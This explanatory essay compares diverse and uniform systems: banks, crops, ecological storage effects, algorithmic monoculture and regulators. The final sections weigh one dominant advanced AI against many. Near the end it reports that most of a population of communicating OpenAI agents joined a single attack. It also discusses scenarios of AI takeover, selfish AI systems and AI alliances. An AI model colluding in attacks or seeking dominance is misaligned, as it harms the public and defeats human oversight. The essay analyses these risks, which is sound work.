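If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 1% of the time. If a bank instead splits its money equally, it survives when one asset loses half its value, because it loses only 25%. It fails only if one asset becomes worthless or both lose half their value, which happens 4.6% of the time. No other split is safer, so both banks choose this one. This cuts each bank's own risk by more than half but raises the chance that both fail together from 1% to 4.6%.

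Whether this makes the public worse off depends on the cost of a joint failure. If a joint failure costs twice as much as a single one, identical portfolios are better because they lead to fewer failures overall. If it costs more than five times as much, the public is better off when each bank holds a different asset. The banks have no reason to consider the cost to the public, since each pays only for its own failure.

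*Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, an article on the economists' site VoxEU, gives further reasons why banks become alike. A manager who loses money when everyone else does is less likely to be fired than one who loses it alone. Banks also insure one another too heavily, which makes individual failures rarer but joint failures more common.

### What can keep differences alive

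Agents can stay different without a planner if being rare is an advantage. Suppose a healthy field of variety A yields 10 tonnes and a healthy field of variety B yields 9. Disease reduces each variety's yield by 6 tonnes times its share of all the fields, because it spreads more easily through a common variety. If almost everyone grows A, a field of A yields only about 4 tonnes, while a field of B yields nearly 9. Farmers copy whichever variety did better, so B spreads until the two yields are equal, with about 58% of the fields growing A.

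Copying maintains the mixture here because farmers gain by copying whichever variety is rarer. But being rare protects a variety only if it would be nearly good enough anyway. If a healthy field of B yielded only 3 tonnes, farmers would drop B altogether, even if it could survive a future disease that would destroy A.

In a changing environment, competing species can also survive through what ecologists call the storage effect. *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism* lists the conditions for this: species must respond differently to the same environment, competition must change with the environment, and each species must have some way of enduring bad periods.

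Suppose two species of tree share a forest. A tenth of the adults die each year, and seedlings compete for the gaps. In wet years, each adult of species A produces five times as many seedlings as each adult of species B, and in dry years the ratio is reversed. If B is very rare, its numbers are multiplied by 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in a dry year and by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in a wet year, so it grows by 29% over one year of each kind. A gains much less from its good years, because it already fills most of the forest and its seedlings compete mainly with one another.

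The long-lived adults provide the storage. If every adult died each year, B would multiply by five in a dry year and shrink to a fifth in a wet one, so the two would cancel out. Savings can similarly help a firm with an unfashionable method survive bad years. Both kinds of storage run out if the bad years continue. After 30 wet years in a row, B would be down to 8% of its original numbers.

*How the storage effect and the number of temporal niches affect biodiversity* (Meyer, Steinmetz and Shnerb, 2022) found that two competing species coexist for less time under random variation than under regular seasons, because random variation sometimes brings a long run of bad years. *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology* found that diversity fell in a model with a seed bank when similar years tended to follow one another. Ecologists disagree about how much the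 storage effect matters in nature. In 2023 Simon Stump and David Vasseur argued that even a small difference in how well two species do on average can outweigh it.

Markets can reward investors for knowing something that others don't. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to collect, because then nobody could profit by collecting it. Suppose a report on a mine costs 30, and the investors who buy it share a trading profit of 100. Three buyers make money, but a fourth would reduce each share to 25, less than the report costs. The fourth investor would do better to buy a report that nobody else has, as long as it contains something useful.

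Firms that share an algorithm can still gain by acting differently. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines firms that compete for the same candidates, and finds that the total outcome can improve drastically when they choose strategically instead of following the algorithm's ranking. A firm that expects its rivals to pursue the top candidate may do better by approaching someone ranked lower.

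But markets can also reward sameness. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo et al., 2025) found that firms may accept less accurate predictions of what customers will pay if this keeps them in line with a competitor's predictions. The firms then compete less on price, and customers are worse off.

Even a reward for being different may not make agents differ if they start out identical. *The Symmetry Trap* proves this for certain games in which agents do best by making different choices. Suppose two agents each choose between two roads and score a point only if they choose different ones. Both start with a 51% chance of taking the left road. Each can improve by taking the left road slightly less often, so both make the same adjustment and settle at 50%. They then choose different roads only half the time. If one had started at 51% and the other at 49%,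 the same learning rule would have pushed them further apart until they always chose different roads.

### Can a planner preserve diversity?

A regulator could require the two banks to hold different assets. A regulator that tries to minimise the total cost of bank failures is a single optimiser by the definition used so far. It would choose different portfolios whenever a joint failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. One optimiser can therefore preserve diversity if its score includes the harm from joint failures.

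The regulator still needs separate banks to carry out its plan, because a single bank holding both assets would have one balance sheet. But the banks don't need to choose their own portfolios. This weakens the claim that robustness needs independent decision-makers, but not the claim that it needs parts that can fail separately.

The regulator can also be wrong. Suppose it tells one bank to lend to builders and the other to lend to furniture shops, but both kinds of business turn out to depend on house prices. A fall in house prices could then make both banks fail, even though they followed the rules. If the banks had chosen for themselves, one might have noticed the connection, though both might equally have made the same mistake.

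A regulator that assigns portfolios has to know which assets will fail together, but one that limits how much of a market can rely on a single supplier only has to know who uses what. Hedden and Raghavan mention a limit of this kind proposed by critics of monoculture, who would ban any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending across a sector. One of these critics, Kathleen Creel, has also suggested that individual firms add some randomness to their decisions. Both proposals leave firms to find their own alternatives, but neither ensures that those alternatives will fail at different times.

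A planner that preserves diversity today may abandon it later. In a long run of good years, keeping the banks different has a visible cost every year but no visible benefit, so a government under pressure to cut costs could drop the rule for all the banks at once. Several independent regulators would make that less likely, but they can copy one another too. A regulator added to supervise them could also abandon diversity.

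### What separation costs

Separate agents can harm one another. Trade and insurance help them through small shocks, but also let large losses spread from one to the next. Rivals may spend resources on fighting or outdoing each other. And with many agents, there are more chances for one to do something terrible.

Suppose there are five agents and each independently has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous. If any one of them can cause a disaster alone, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the others can stop a dangerous minority, so that a disaster takes at least three dangerous agents, the chance falls to 0.9%. For a single agent with the same fault rate and nobody to stop it, the chance is 10%. So using separate agents can make a disaster about four times as likely or less than a tenth as likely, depending on whether the other agents can contain the dangerous ones.

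If all five agents share the same fault, the chance is 10% in both cases, so having five makes no difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 communicating OpenAI agents joined a single attack in July.

A single system is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when every firm uses one hiring algorithm, investigators can trace unfair outcomes to its ranking. When firms use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and who hires first.

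### One advanced AI system or many

The same considerations come up in a dispute about AI systems far more capable than today's. Some people expect, or hope, that one system will end up in control, while others expect many systems of roughly similar power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level.

The main argument for one system is that it would have no rivals. If its goals were good, it could pursue them without compromising them to stay ahead, and it could prevent wars and dangerous races. With many systems, competition may favour those that put the least effort into helping people. Suppose two groups of AI systems start at the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because it uses some of its resources to help people. The helpful group's share of the total falls to 29% after 100 years and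 1% after 500. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems in roughly this way.

People who prefer many systems reply that a singleton has to have the right goals the first time, because nobody could correct it afterwards. With many systems, developers could learn from the faults of early ones, and well-behaved systems could restrain a dangerous one, as the police restrain criminals. Neither advantage is certain, and restraint works only if defence is at least roughly as easy as attack and the well-behaved systems don't have the same fault as the dangerous one.

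They also disagree about which outcome is more likely. A system that can improve itself might turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, but only if each improvement makes the next one easier and the system improves much faster than rivals can catch up. If progress slows as systems improve, or if training a successor still takes months, several systems may reach similar levels of ability. The weaker ones could then form an alliance against the strongest. A leader with 30% of all resources could defeat any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but perhaps not all seven together.

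An alliance of this kind could keep power divided without making the systems more varied. If all eight descend from one model, or have copied the same successful design, they may balance one another's power and still fail for the same reason.
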